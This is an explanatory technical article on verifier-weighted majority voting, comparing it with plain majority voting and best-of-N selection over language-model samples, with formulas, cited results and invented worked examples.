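# Verifier-weighted majority voting: choosing one answer from many samples by agreement and score

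## What are the samples, the scores and the usual ways of choosing an answer?

Verifier-weighted majority voting chooses one answer from a language model's many attempts at the same problem. It groups the attempts by the answer they reach, adds up the scores that a second model gives to the attempts in each group, and returns the answer with the largest total. This weighted vote combines two simpler rules, which are to choose the most common answer and to choose the answer from the highest-scoring attempt. Researchers have studied all three rules mostly on mathematics, where a long solution ends in a short answer and a program can check whether two attempts agree.

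### Samples and final answers

A language model writes a solution one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program running the model picks one. If the program always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, the same question gives the same solution every time. If it draws each token at random according to the probabilities, the solutions differ. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one different choice early on can change the rest of the solution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Zero amounts to greedy decoding, and higher values make unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used a temperature of 0 when generating one solution per problem and 0.7 when generating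 100. The model that writes the solutions is the generator, one complete solution drawn at random is a sample, and $N$ is the number of samples per problem.

One of their problems asks how much food three German shepherds and two bulldogs eat in a week, if a shepherd needs 5 kilograms a day and a bulldog needs 3. The correct answer is 147 kilograms. Among the attempts they print, from models of two sizes, two reach this answer by first calculating that the dogs eat 21 kilograms a day. Another gets 56 because it counts only one dog of each breed. Another gets 49 because it counts only one shepherd and uses the number of bulldogs, 2, as the kilograms they eat each day.

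Solutions to a problem like this can go wrong in many ways, and the wrong ones need not reach the same answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) based a method on this in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They hypothesized that correct solutions, even when they use different reasoning, agree on the answer more often than incorrect ones do. This is only a tendency, and it fails when a mistake is tempting enough that many samples make it.

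The final answer is the short result, such as the number 147, that a program extracts from the end of a sample. Two samples agree when their final answers match, even if the text before those answers differs. Wang and colleagues prompted their models to close with the phrase "The answer is" and, for arithmetic, took the first number after it. When every answer is a whole number, the program can compare strings of characters, as in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022). For fractions and formulas, the program must first rewrite each answer in a standard form so that different ways of writing the same thing match.

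### Coverage, and the trouble with having the right answer

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct. It is the ceiling for any rule that picks from the samples, since no rule can pick an answer that isn't there. If a single sample solves some problem with probability $p$, then at least one of $N$ independent samples solves it with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If a generator answers a problem correctly only 1% of the time, the chance that at least one sample is correct is 63% with 100 samples and nearly 100% with 1,000.

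Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how far this goes. They drew a large number $N$ of samples per problem, counted the correct ones, $C$, and estimated the chance that a smaller set of $k$ samples would include a correct one as

$$1-\binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

The ratio is the chance that $k$ samples picked from the $N$ are all wrong. Averaging the estimate over problems gives coverage at $k$ samples, which many papers call pass@k. On 128 competition problems, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried choosing an answer by counting, by top score and by weighted vote, and the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. With 10,000 samples, that rule returned a wrong answer on more than half of the problems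 even though the samples included a correct one.

Brown and colleagues checked whether the extra coverage came mostly from luck, with correct answers reached despite invalid reasoning. They read 105 solutions with correct final answers and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them, including most of those from problems the model rarely solved. These were easier, grade-school problems, so the result may not hold for the harder set, but it suggests that correct solutions usually contain valid reasoning that a good judge could recognize.

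Some answers can be checked automatically, such as formal proofs with a proof checker or code with unit tests. For these tasks, higher coverage leads more or less directly to more problems solved. Ordinary word problems have no such checker.

### Verifiers

A verifier is a learned model that reads a problem and a sample and scores how likely the sample is to be correct. Many papers call it a reward model. It is usually a language model modified to output a number. Using the generator's own probabilities as scores would take less compute, but Wang and colleagues found that their model gave about the same probability to its correct and incorrect solutions, which is why a separate model is used.

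An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from final answers alone. Cobbe and colleagues first trained their generator briefly on a set of problems with known answers. They then drew 100 samples for each problem and labelled a sample 1 if its final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The verifier learned to predict the label from the text. For a sample with label $y$ and predicted score $r$ between 0 and 1, the usual quantity to minimise in training is the cross-entropy,

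$$-\big[\,y\log r+(1-y)\log(1-r)\,\big],$$

which is small when $r$ is close to the label and grows without limit for a confident mistake. (Cobbe and colleagues used squared error instead, and report that the choice hardly mattered.) The labels are cheap, because they take nothing beyond an answer key.

A process reward model (PRM) scores each reasoning step, so training one requires step labels, which an answer key doesn't provide. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to mark steps as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. In *Math-Shepherd*, Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023) labeled steps automatically. They had another model finish the solution eight times from each step and checked how often it reached the right answer. A "hard" label is 1 if any completion succeeds,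 and a "soft" label is the fraction that succeed, so three successes out of eight give a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.375. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) still defines automatic labels in these two ways.

To compare whole samples, we have to combine each sample's step scores into a single number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them. If we read each score as the probability that its step is correct given the steps before it, the product is the probability that every step is correct. Peiyi Wang and colleagues took the lowest score instead. The two methods can give very different results. For example, ten steps scored at 0.95 each have a product of 0.60 and a minimum of 0.95.

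Both kinds of verifier learn from flawed labels. An ORM's training data counts a solution as correct if faulty reasoning happens to reach the right answer, and it doesn't show where a wrong solution made its mistake. Lightman and colleagues found evidence that the first flaw makes ORMs worse at choosing solutions, since small ORMs did noticeably better when trained on labels from a large PRM instead of final-answer checks. Automatic step labels measure whether a solution can still succeed, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is right, because the model that finishes the solution may recover from a bad step or fail after a good one. *SCAN* (2025) attributes the noise in these labels mainly to the limits of that model.

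In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested process reward models (PRMs) on finding the first wrong step in a solution, using a measure that combines accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions. A PRM trained on 860,000 automatically labelled samples scored 40.1, while one trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples scored 56.5. They also collected solutions with a right answer but a wrong step. Every open PRM they tested, except the two they were releasing, detected the error in fewer than half of these on average.

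But the order reversed when the same two PRMs were used to choose one of eight samples, with the automatically labelled one reaching 65.9% and the human-labelled one 64.9%. The gap is small, but a plausible reason for it is that only the final answer is graded in this test, so a verifier isn't penalised for giving a high score to a sloppy solution that ends with the right number. A verifier that is bad at finding mistakes can therefore still be of some use for choosing answers.

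### Majority vote and best-of-N

Write $a_i$ for the final answer of sample $i$ and $r_i$ for its score. The majority vote, which Wang, Wei and colleagues named self-consistency, uses no scores and returns the most frequent final answer:

$$\hat a_{\text{maj}}=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1(a_i=a),$$

where $\mathbb 1(a_i=a)$ is 1 if sample $i$ ends in answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. "Majority" is a loose name, since the winner can have well under half of the votes. In 2022 this rule, with 40 samples, took Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4% on grade-school problems, with no extra training at all. What it ignores is quality. A careful solution and a botched one get one vote each.

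Best-of-N returns the final answer of the highest-scored sample:

$$\hat a_{\text{best}}=a_{i^*},\qquad i^*=\arg\max_i r_i.$$

Cobbe and colleagues used 100 samples and a verifier to get a 6-billion-parameter model to slightly outperform a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that had a single guess. Best-of-N ignores agreement, so it picks one stray sample over ninety that share an answer if the stray has the highest score. Drawing more samples makes such strays more likely, and accuracy can eventually fall.

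Suppose six samples of the dog-food problem come back with the following (invented) scores.

| Final answer | Scores of the samples that reach it |
|---|---|
| 56 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 |
| 147 | 0.7, 0.6 |
| 49 | 0.9 |

The majority vote returns 56 because three samples end in it, even though their scores are poor. Best-of-N returns 49, the answer from the single highest-scored sample. Neither method returns 147, although two of the three best-scored samples end in it.

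Whether majority voting or best-of-N does better depends on the verifier and the problems. Lightman and colleagues tested both on recent exams, with 100 samples per question. On AP Calculus, the majority vote got 80.0% and best-of-N with an ORM got 68.9%. On the AMC 10 and 12, two American school contests, the majority vote got 32.8% and best-of-N with the ORM got 49.1%. Best-of-N with their PRM, which was trained with a great deal of human labelling, beat both on every exam. Most verifiers are not that good, and choosing by their scores can be worse than taking a majority vote. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, with eight samples from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the majority vote averaged 66.2% over seven benchmarks, while best-of-N with seven PRMs released by other groups averaged between 61.6% and 64.9%. Best-of-N with their own best PRM reached 69.3%, where coverage was 74.7%.

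### The benchmarks

A few sets of problems recur in this research:

- GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, has 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps and end in a whole number.
- MATH, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), has 12,500 high-school competition problems in five levels of difficulty; MATH500 is the 500 test problems that Lightman and colleagues held back for evaluation when they moved the rest of the test set into training.
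- AIME is a yearly American contest for strong high-school students, with 15 questions to a paper and two papers a year, so that one problem in a year's set of 30 is worth 3.3 percentage points.
- GPQA has 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which experts score 65% and skilled outsiders with web access 34%, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026); its Diamond subset is the hardest 198.

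Coverage is much less informative on GPQA than on the other benchmarks, because ten random guesses among four options include the right one 94% of the time.

GSM8K and MATH are old tests, and strong models now score near the top of both. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports that a model passed 90% on GSM8K about three years after the test's release, and that OpenAI's o1 was almost perfect on MATH in December 2024. On AIME, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports 97% for GPT-5.5, and it concludes that such contests remain useful mainly for evaluating smaller models and measuring the effect of new methods. These tests therefore still work for comparing selection rules. If two rules choose from the same samples, the difference in accuracy comes from the rules, even when the model that produced the samples is old, though the accuracy figures themselves don't show what models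 can do today.

A benchmark can show that another rule beats the majority vote only if coverage is noticeably higher than the vote's score. In the eight-sample tests by Zhang and colleagues, the vote scored 96.7% on GSM8K and coverage was 98.1%, so a better rule could gain at most 1.4 points. On OlympiadBench, a harder collection, the figures were 44.4% and 59.6%. If a rule does no better than the vote on GSM8K, the reason may be that there was little left to improve.

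The number of samples that agree on an answer and the scores of those samples are both evidence about whether the answer is right, but each of the usual rules uses only one of them. Can combining agreement and scores do better than using either alone, and does any advantage last as $N$ grows?

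## How does a weighted vote work, step by step?

A weighted vote combines agreement and scores. Each sample votes for its own final answer, with a weight equal to the sample's score. The procedure has six steps.

1. Draw $N$ samples from the generator.
2. Extract the final answer from each sample, and drop any sample that has none.
3. Put samples with equivalent answers into one group.
4. Run the verifier on each sample to get its score.
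5. Add up the scores within each group.
6. Return the answer whose group has the largest total.

With $a_i$ for the final answer of sample $i$ and $r_i$ for its score, as before, the rule is

$$\hat a_{\text{wv}}=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1(a_i=a)\,r_i.$$

This is the majority vote formula with $r_i$ included. If the verifier gives every sample the same positive score, both rules return the same answer.

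The rule comes from *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which calls it the "voting verifier". They were worried about problems where most samples make the same mistake while a minority reason well. They weighted each sample's vote by their verifier's estimate of the probability that the solution leads to the correct answer. They drew 100 samples per problem, 20 from each of five prompts with different worked examples, to make the samples more varied.

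Wang and colleagues had tried the same kind of sum a few months earlier, weighting each sample by its probability under the generator. Because those probabilities hardly differed between samples, the sum did about as well as a plain majority vote. Li and colleagues instead took the weights from a separate model trained on right and wrong solutions.

The formula returns an answer, but a reader may also want to see a solution. Uesato and colleagues, who had people check the reasoning as well as the answer, therefore added a second stage:

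$$i^*=\arg\max_{i\,:\,a_i=\hat a_{\text{wv}}} r_i.$$

They showed the highest-scored sample among those that ended in the winning answer. For the plain majority vote they had no scores, so they showed a random sample from the winning group.

The rule has since gained several names. Uesato and colleagues called it RM-weighted decoding (RM is short for reward model), and Lightman and colleagues called it RM-weighted voting. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) calls it weighted self-consistency. Another name is "best-of-N weighted", which is easy to confuse with ordinary best-of-N.

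### Ten samples, three winners

Here are ten samples for one problem, with invented scores. The correct answer is 42.

| Final answer | Scores | Votes | Mean score | Highest score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| 36 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 17 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The majority vote returns 36, best-of-N returns 17, and the weighted vote returns 42. With the second stage, the reader sees the sample that scored 0.9.

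A group's total is its number of votes times its mean score, so 42 gets $4\times0.75=3$ and 36 gets $5\times0.36=1.8$. An answer half as common as another beats it if its mean score is more than twice as high. The answer 17 has a high mean score, but it comes from only one sample, so its total can't exceed 1 when scores run from 0 to 1. Any two samples that agree on another answer will outvote it if their mean score is above 0.5.

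The vote depends on step 3, where the program has to recognise equal answers written in different forms, such as $\frac{1}{\sqrt3}$ and $\frac{\sqrt3}{3}$. *Iterative Deepening Sampling as Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives this example and describes the common solution, a symbolic checker that tests whether two expressions are equal. Montgomery and colleagues used one called Math-Verify to compare samples with reference answers when they labelled their training data.

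Missed matches can change the result. Suppose two of the four samples that reach 42 write it as 84/2, and the program counts that as a different answer. Either form can then total at most $0.9+0.8=1.7$, so 36 wins with 1.8. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it never compares answers.

### One score from many steps

A PRM scores each step of a sample, so we have to combine those scores into one before the vote. Common choices are their product, their minimum, and the last step's score alone.

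The sensible choice depends on what the PRM learned to predict, as Zhang and colleagues point out. If each score is the probability that a particular step is correct, a product or a minimum is reasonable. A PRM trained on automatic labels instead predicts the chance of reaching the right answer from the current step. These predictions overlap, since each one already reflects the steps before it. If such a PRM gives a ten-step solution a 0.7 chance at every step, the product is about 0.03, even though no single estimate was below 0.7. The last score is the natural one to use here because it takes the whole solution into account.

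The experiments support this argument. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score did much better than the product or minimum for several PRMs trained on automatic labels. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) compared ways of combining step scores under both best-of-N and weighted voting. The last score did rather badly for PRMs trained on PRM800K's human labels and much better for those trained on Math-Shepherd's automatic labels.

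For a given PRM, the method of turning step scores into one score often matters little. When Lightman and colleagues chose the best of 1,860 samples, the product got 78.2% and the minimum 77.6%. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared the last score with the product in choosing one of eight samples. With one generator, the last score averaged 40.7% and the product 40.6%. With another, the last score averaged 24.7% and the product 23.7%.

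But those are best-of-N tests, where only the order of the scores matters. A weighted vote also depends on their size. Lightman and colleagues note that the product of the step scores is slightly biased against solutions with more steps, and this bias can add up when a vote sums the products. If every step scores 0.95, the product is 0.77 for a five-step solution and 0.36 for a twenty-step one, so one short solution outweighs two long ones whose steps are just as good. With the minimum step score instead, each of the three solutions would have a weight of 0.95.

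*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of combining step scores in a weighted vote, using 25 samples from a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, a 7-billion-parameter PRM and five benchmarks. Average accuracy was 61.1% with the minimum step score, 59.4% with the product and 56.9% with the mean. The gap between minimum and product comes almost entirely from one benchmark of 100 logic puzzles, where the minimum scored 65.3% and the product 56.2%. On the other four benchmarks, the two were within half a point of each other.

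The mean was the worst of the three on every benchmark. This may be because one mistake lowers the mean only slightly. If nine steps score 0.95 and one scores 0.1, the mean is still 0.87, while the product is 0.06.

Combining the step scores within a sample is a separate decision from combining the samples. *SCAN* tries the minimum step score and the last step score, each with best-of-N and with a weighted vote. In its results, voting did better than taking the sample with the highest minimum score.

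### Sum, mean or maximum within a group

We could also combine the scores within a group in some way other than adding them. Taking the maximum gives the same answer as best-of-N, because the group with the highest maximum contains the highest-scored sample.

Taking the mean of an answer's scores instead of their sum removes the effect of frequency. In the ten-sample example, the mean picks 17, whose only sample scored 0.97. Wang and colleagues tested the mean with the generator's own probabilities as weights, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.1% for the sum to 22.1%. This case is extreme because the weights were nearly equal, so most of the useful information was in the number of votes, which the mean ignores. The mean probably also favoured rare answers, since the mean of one or two scores varies more than the mean of twenty and is more likely to be highest by chance.

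Some rules start from the mean and then bring frequency back in. One that Montgomery and colleagues tested, called pessimistic verification, subtracts a penalty that is larger for small groups. If answer $a$ has $n_a$ samples with mean score $\bar r_a$, the rule picks the answer with the largest value of

$$\bar r_a-\alpha\,\frac{\ln N}{n_a+1}.$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.5. In the ten-sample example this gives 0.52 for 42, 0.17 for 36 and 0.39 for 17, so the correct answer wins again. They compared this rule with the ordinary weighted vote on four benchmarks, using 32 samples per problem, and the accuracies never differed by more than 0.6 points.

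*Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025) adds the two kinds of evidence instead of multiplying them. It rescales the answers' mean scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, does the same with their frequencies, and averages the two numbers for each answer. In the example, 42 gets 0.69 and the other two answers get 0.5 each. An answer that comes last on one measure can still get 0.5 from the other, whereas a sum of scores is small whenever the mean score is close to 0.

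### Why the scale of the scores matters

A change to the scores that keeps their order can change the result of a weighted vote, but not the result of best-of-N. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, object to summing scores because the result is "sensitive to the scaling of the scores".

Multiplying every score by the same positive number is harmless, since it multiplies every total by that number too. Adding a constant $c$ to every score is a different matter. A group with $n_a$ samples and total $S_a$ then has a new total of

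$$S_a+c\,n_a,$$

and the larger $c$ is, the more the number of votes decides. In the example, 42 has $3.0+4c$ and 36 has $1.8+5c$, so 36 takes the lead once $c$ is above 1.2. With $c=2$ the totals are 11.0 for 42, 11.8 for 36 and 2.97 for 17. Best-of-N still returns 17, as it did before, but the weighted vote now agrees with the plain majority vote.

Subtracting a constant does the opposite. With $c=-1$ every score is negative, and the totals are $-1.0$ for 42, $-3.2$ for 36 and $-0.03$ for 17. The largest total is $-0.03$, so 17 wins. Each extra vote now lowers an answer's total.

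This can happen in practice because some verifiers produce scores with no natural zero. Montgomery and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of samples, one correct with score $r_i$ and one incorrect with score $r_j$, to minimise

$$-\log\sigma(r_i-r_j),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

This expression depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change it. A small added penalty on the squares of the scores keeps them centred around zero. Raw scores like these can be negative, so it is safer to convert them into positive numbers before summing.

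Different functions can turn raw scores into vote weights, and the choice affects the vote. The function $\sigma$ turns raw scores of 2 and 4 into 0.88 and 0.98, which are almost equal votes. The exponential function makes the second vote 7.4 times as large as the first. Both functions preserve the order of the scores, so best-of-N would pick the same answer with either.

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, use the exponential. They replace each score with

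$$w_i=\frac{e^{r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{r_j/T}}$$

and sum these weights instead. The denominator is the same for all samples of a problem, so it doesn't affect which answer wins. The exponential makes every vote positive, and a constant added to all scores cancels out. The number $T$ (a temperature, though unrelated to the one used in sampling) controls how much the scores count. A very high $T$ makes all votes nearly equal, and a very low one lets the top sample decide alone. In the ten-sample example, $T=2$ picks 36, $T=1$ picks 42 and $T=0.1$ picks 17.

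The drawback is that $T$ has to suit the spread of the scores. Taubenfeld and colleagues had no separate verifier and asked the generator to judge its own samples. The score that worked best was the probability that the model gave to the verdict "1", meaning correct. These probabilities were close together, so the researchers needed a low $T$, which they tuned on a tenth of the data. Ten samples weighted this way were as accurate as a majority vote over 18.6 samples on average. Without the exponential step, ten weighted samples matched a majority vote over only 14.8. *VecCISC* (2026) applies the same formula to scores from a second language model and also searches for a good $T$.

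Kang and colleagues avoid the problem by using ranks. They sort the samples by score, and the sample in place $k$ gets a vote of $(N-k+1)^p$. With $p=1$, the ten samples get votes from 10 down to 1, and the totals are 30 for the answer 42, 15 for 36 and 10 for 17. Rescaling the scores doesn't change these totals as long as the order stays the same. However, ranks discard the size of the gaps between scores, so the first sample beats the second by the same margin whether their scores are 0.97 and 0.96 or 0.97 and 0.10.

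### Between the majority vote and best-of-N

We can also let the vote be any function of the score, which is how *Best-of-Majority* (2025) writes the rule. A simple choice is to raise each score to a power $\alpha\ge 0$:

$$\hat a_\alpha=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1(a_i=a)\,r_i^{\alpha}.$$

For positive scores, $\alpha=0$ makes every vote equal to 1 and gives the majority vote, while $\alpha=1$ gives the ordinary weighted vote. As $\alpha$ grows, the highest score becomes larger and larger relative to the others, until its sample outweighs all the rest combined and the rule is the same as best-of-N. These are the totals for the ten samples:

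| $\alpha$ | 42 | 36 | 17 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 36 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.97 | 42 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 42 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.001 | 0.74 | 17 |

In this example, the correct answer wins for every $\alpha$ from about 0.3 to just under 7, so the exponent doesn't need precise tuning.

The power rule is equivalent to applying the exponential weights of Taubenfeld and colleagues to the logarithms of the scores with $T=1/\alpha$, since $r^\alpha=e^{\alpha\ln r}$. In practice, the rules differ in that the relative weights stay the same under the power rule when we multiply all scores by a positive constant, and under the exponential rule when we add a constant to all scores.

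Besides being a convenient midpoint, $\alpha=1$ has a probabilistic interpretation. Fadeeva and colleagues describe the weighted vote as a form of importance sampling, which means drawing from one distribution and reweighting the draws to learn about another. Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the generator writes solution $y$, and let $V(y)$ be the verifier's score. If the score is calibrated, $P(y)V(y)$ is the probability that the generator writes $y$ and that $y$ is correct. Samples already appear in proportion to $P$, so we only have to weight each one by $V$. Each group's total, divided by $N$, then estimates how often the generator reaches that answer with a correct solution. Other exponents lack this interpretation, and so does $\alpha=1$ when the scores are badly calibrated, so in those cases the exponent is just a setting to tune.

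### The cost of scoring

A weighted vote takes the same work as a majority vote, plus one run of the verifier per sample. For a verifier that outputs a number, this run is a single forward pass, which processes the whole text at once. Generating the sample is much slower because the model has to produce its tokens one after another. A PRM can also score all the steps of a solution in a single pass, as Lightman and colleagues did.

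Montgomery and colleagues measured the compute used by a 32-billion-parameter generator and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier on AIME problems. Generating 32 samples took 1,434 seconds on one processor, and scoring them took 1.66 seconds. Scoring added 2% to the number of arithmetic operations. They reduced the compute for scoring partly by giving the verifier only the final write-up of each sample, without the long reasoning before it, which also improved accuracy. By comparison, a verifier that writes out its own reasoning before giving a verdict took 3,424 seconds to produce two verdicts per sample, more than twice as long as generating the samples.

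Scoring can take more compute than this. The PRM that Fadeeva and colleagues used was nearly five times as large as their generator. With 25 samples per problem, a majority vote took 44.6 trillion operations and a weighted vote took 253.1 trillion, enough for a majority vote over about 140 samples. A weighted vote over 5 samples took 52.0 trillion operations and averaged 54.5%, while the majority vote over 25 samples averaged 56.2% with less compute. With a small generator and a large verifier, it can therefore be better to use the compute to draw more samples.

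The verifier can also be tiny. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) trains a two-layer network to score steps from the internal values that the generator already computes while writing. The network adds less than a millionth to the operations per step. In all six comparisons, weighted votes over the same 64 samples were more accurate with its scores than with those of a 7-billion-parameter PRM, by 0.5 to 4.2 points.

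## Why does the single highest-scored sample get worse as more are drawn?

Best-of-N uses only the highest score, so its accuracy with many samples depends on which samples score highest of all. Each extra sample is another chance to draw a correct solution or a false positive, meaning a wrong sample that the verifier scores highly. If some false positives score above every correct sample, a large enough draw will almost certainly include one, and best-of-N will return its answer. A rule's limit accuracy is the accuracy it approaches as $N$ grows without bound. For best-of-N, this is the share of correct samples among those with the very highest scores, however good the verifier is on the rest.

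### One false positive in a thousand

Suppose a generator's samples for one problem fall into these groups (the numbers are invented).

| Share of samples | Final answer | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | correct | evenly from 0.3 to 0.9 |
| 45% | one shared wrong answer | evenly from 0.1 to 0.6 |
| 14.9% | scattered wrong answers | evenly from 0.1 to 0.6 |
| 0.1% | wrong (false positives) | 0.99 |

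The verifier does well on average. Correct samples have a mean score of 0.6 and wrong ones 0.35, and a random correct sample outscores a random wrong one 85% of the time.

Best-of-N is right if the draw includes no false positive and the highest-scored of the other samples is correct. With 30 samples or more, the second condition almost always holds. Half of the correct samples, or 20% of all samples, score above 0.6, where they beat every wrong sample except a false positive. The chance that 30 samples include none of these is $0.8^{30}$, about 0.1%. From there on, accuracy is very nearly the chance of drawing no false positive:

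$$0.999^{30}\approx 0.97,\qquad 0.999^{100}\approx 0.90,\qquad 0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37.$$

For smaller $N$ we also have to count the times when a correct sample wins with a score below 0.6. The full calculation gives this curve:

| $N$ | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 22 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N accuracy | 40% | 57% | 79% | 92% | 97.4% | 97.0% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |

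Accuracy peaks at 22 samples and then falls towards zero, while coverage keeps approaching 100%.

The start and the end of the curve depend on different properties of the verifier. If $p$ is the chance that one sample is correct and $A$ is the chance that a random correct sample outscores a random wrong one, then going from one sample to two changes accuracy by

$$p(1-p)(2A-1).$$

So the first gain depends on how well the verifier ranks samples on average, which the false positives hardly affect. Removing them would raise $A$ only from 0.849 to 0.850, but it would raise the accuracy approached as the number of samples grows without bound from 0 to 100%.

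Best-of-N's accuracy can also approach a value in between. If three correct samples scored 0.99 for every false positive that did, and best-of-N broke ties at random, its accuracy would approach 75% as more samples were drawn.

### When more samples hurt

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, give a general formula for the limit. Suppose we accept only samples that score above some threshold. Let $T$ be the share of correct samples that pass and $F$ the share of wrong ones. Plotting $T$ against $F$ for every threshold gives the verifier's ROC curve for that problem. The strictest thresholds accept almost nothing, so they sit near the origin. If the curve starts at the origin and is smooth there, the limit accuracy is

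$$\frac{T'(0)\,p}{T'(0)\,p+(1-p)}.$$

The slope $T'(0)$ is a correct sample's chance of getting one of the very highest scores divided by a wrong sample's chance. In the invented population it is 0. With $p=0.4$, a limit accuracy of 90% would need a slope of 13.5.

They also prove that extra samples never reduce best-of-N accuracy on a problem where the ROC curve is concave, which means that a higher score never comes with a lower chance of being correct. Accuracy can therefore fall only if higher-scored samples are worse over some range of scores. This can't happen if the scores are calibrated on that problem, so that, for example, 70% of the samples scored 0.7 are correct. Calibration over a whole benchmark isn't enough, because a verifier can be right on average and still make its worst errors among one problem's highest scores.

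The curve can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the same four patterns and proves, under its assumptions, that the curve has at most one turning point.

The success rate can also level off well below 100% without falling. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a question from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The generator answered it correctly 30% of the time. Best-of-N did much better, but its success rate stayed below 80% even with large $N$, because the scores of correct and wrong samples overlapped.

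Verifiers that only accept or reject have a similar ceiling. In the notation of *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), the verifier accepts a correct sample with probability $\tau$ and a wrong one with probability $f$. If we pick at random among the accepted samples, the chance of a correct one is

$$\frac{p\tau}{p\tau+(1-p)f}.$$

This expression does not depend on $N$. Drawing more samples makes the verifier more likely to accept at least one, but it does not change the proportion of accepted samples that are correct.

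*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) tested how much harm such errors do by adding them to a perfect checker. Hou drew 32 samples from a 1-billion-parameter model for each of 512 GSM8K questions and flipped each of the checker's verdicts with a fixed probability.

| Verdicts flipped | Best-of-32 accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 77.2% |
| 10% | 53.1% |
| 30% | 28.7% |
| 50% | 21.1% |

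A single sample was right 20.9% of the time and the majority vote 45.5%. Flipping 30% of the verdicts therefore made best-of-N much worse than the majority vote, which used no verifier.

The formula above helps explain the size of the loss. If 10% of verdicts are flipped, then on a problem the generator solves 20% of the time, the verifier accepts 18 correct samples for every 8 wrong ones, so best-of-N can reach about 69%. On a problem it solves 2% of the time, the ratio is 1.8 to 9.8 and the ceiling is about 16%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found a related effect, in which accepted answers were more often false when the model had needed more attempts to get one accepted. Extra samples add most to coverage on hard problems, where accepted answers are also least trustworthy.

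### The first evidence and an early remedy

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K with a 6-billion-parameter verifier rose up to 400 samples per problem and then began to fall. They suggested that the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" eventually outweighed the benefits of a larger search. These solutions were ordinary samples from the generator, not written to fool the verifier, and the search selected them for their high scores.

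The verifier's training data may have made this decline more likely. With 100 samples per training problem, an error that appears once in 1,000 samples would turn up for only about one problem in ten. A search over thousands of samples can therefore turn up kinds of mistakes that were rare in the verifier's training data.

The peak at 400 also reflects an average over the benchmark. Accuracy probably kept improving on some problems, where correct samples scored highest, but had already started to decline on others. Overall accuracy fell once the losses outweighed the gains.

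To address this, they ranked the samples by score, kept the top $k$, and took a majority vote among those. The best $k$ was 3 to 5 with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200.

In the invented population, a draw of 1,000 samples contains one false positive on average, which is enough to reduce best-of-N accuracy to 37%. In a vote among the top ten, the other nine or so samples are almost certainly correct. Even if the false positives all share an answer, they can win only if there are at least five of them, which happens less than 1% of the time.

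But $k$ has to grow with $N$. A draw of 20,000 samples would contain about 20 false positives, enough to fill all ten places. Keeping the top 1% instead would give 200 samples, about 180 of them correct. This fits Cobbe and colleagues' finding that the best $k$ was larger when there were more samples.

The top-$k$ vote is a forerunner of the weighted vote because it uses both scores and agreement. It gives the top $k$ samples a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0, while a weighted vote uses the scores themselves as weights.

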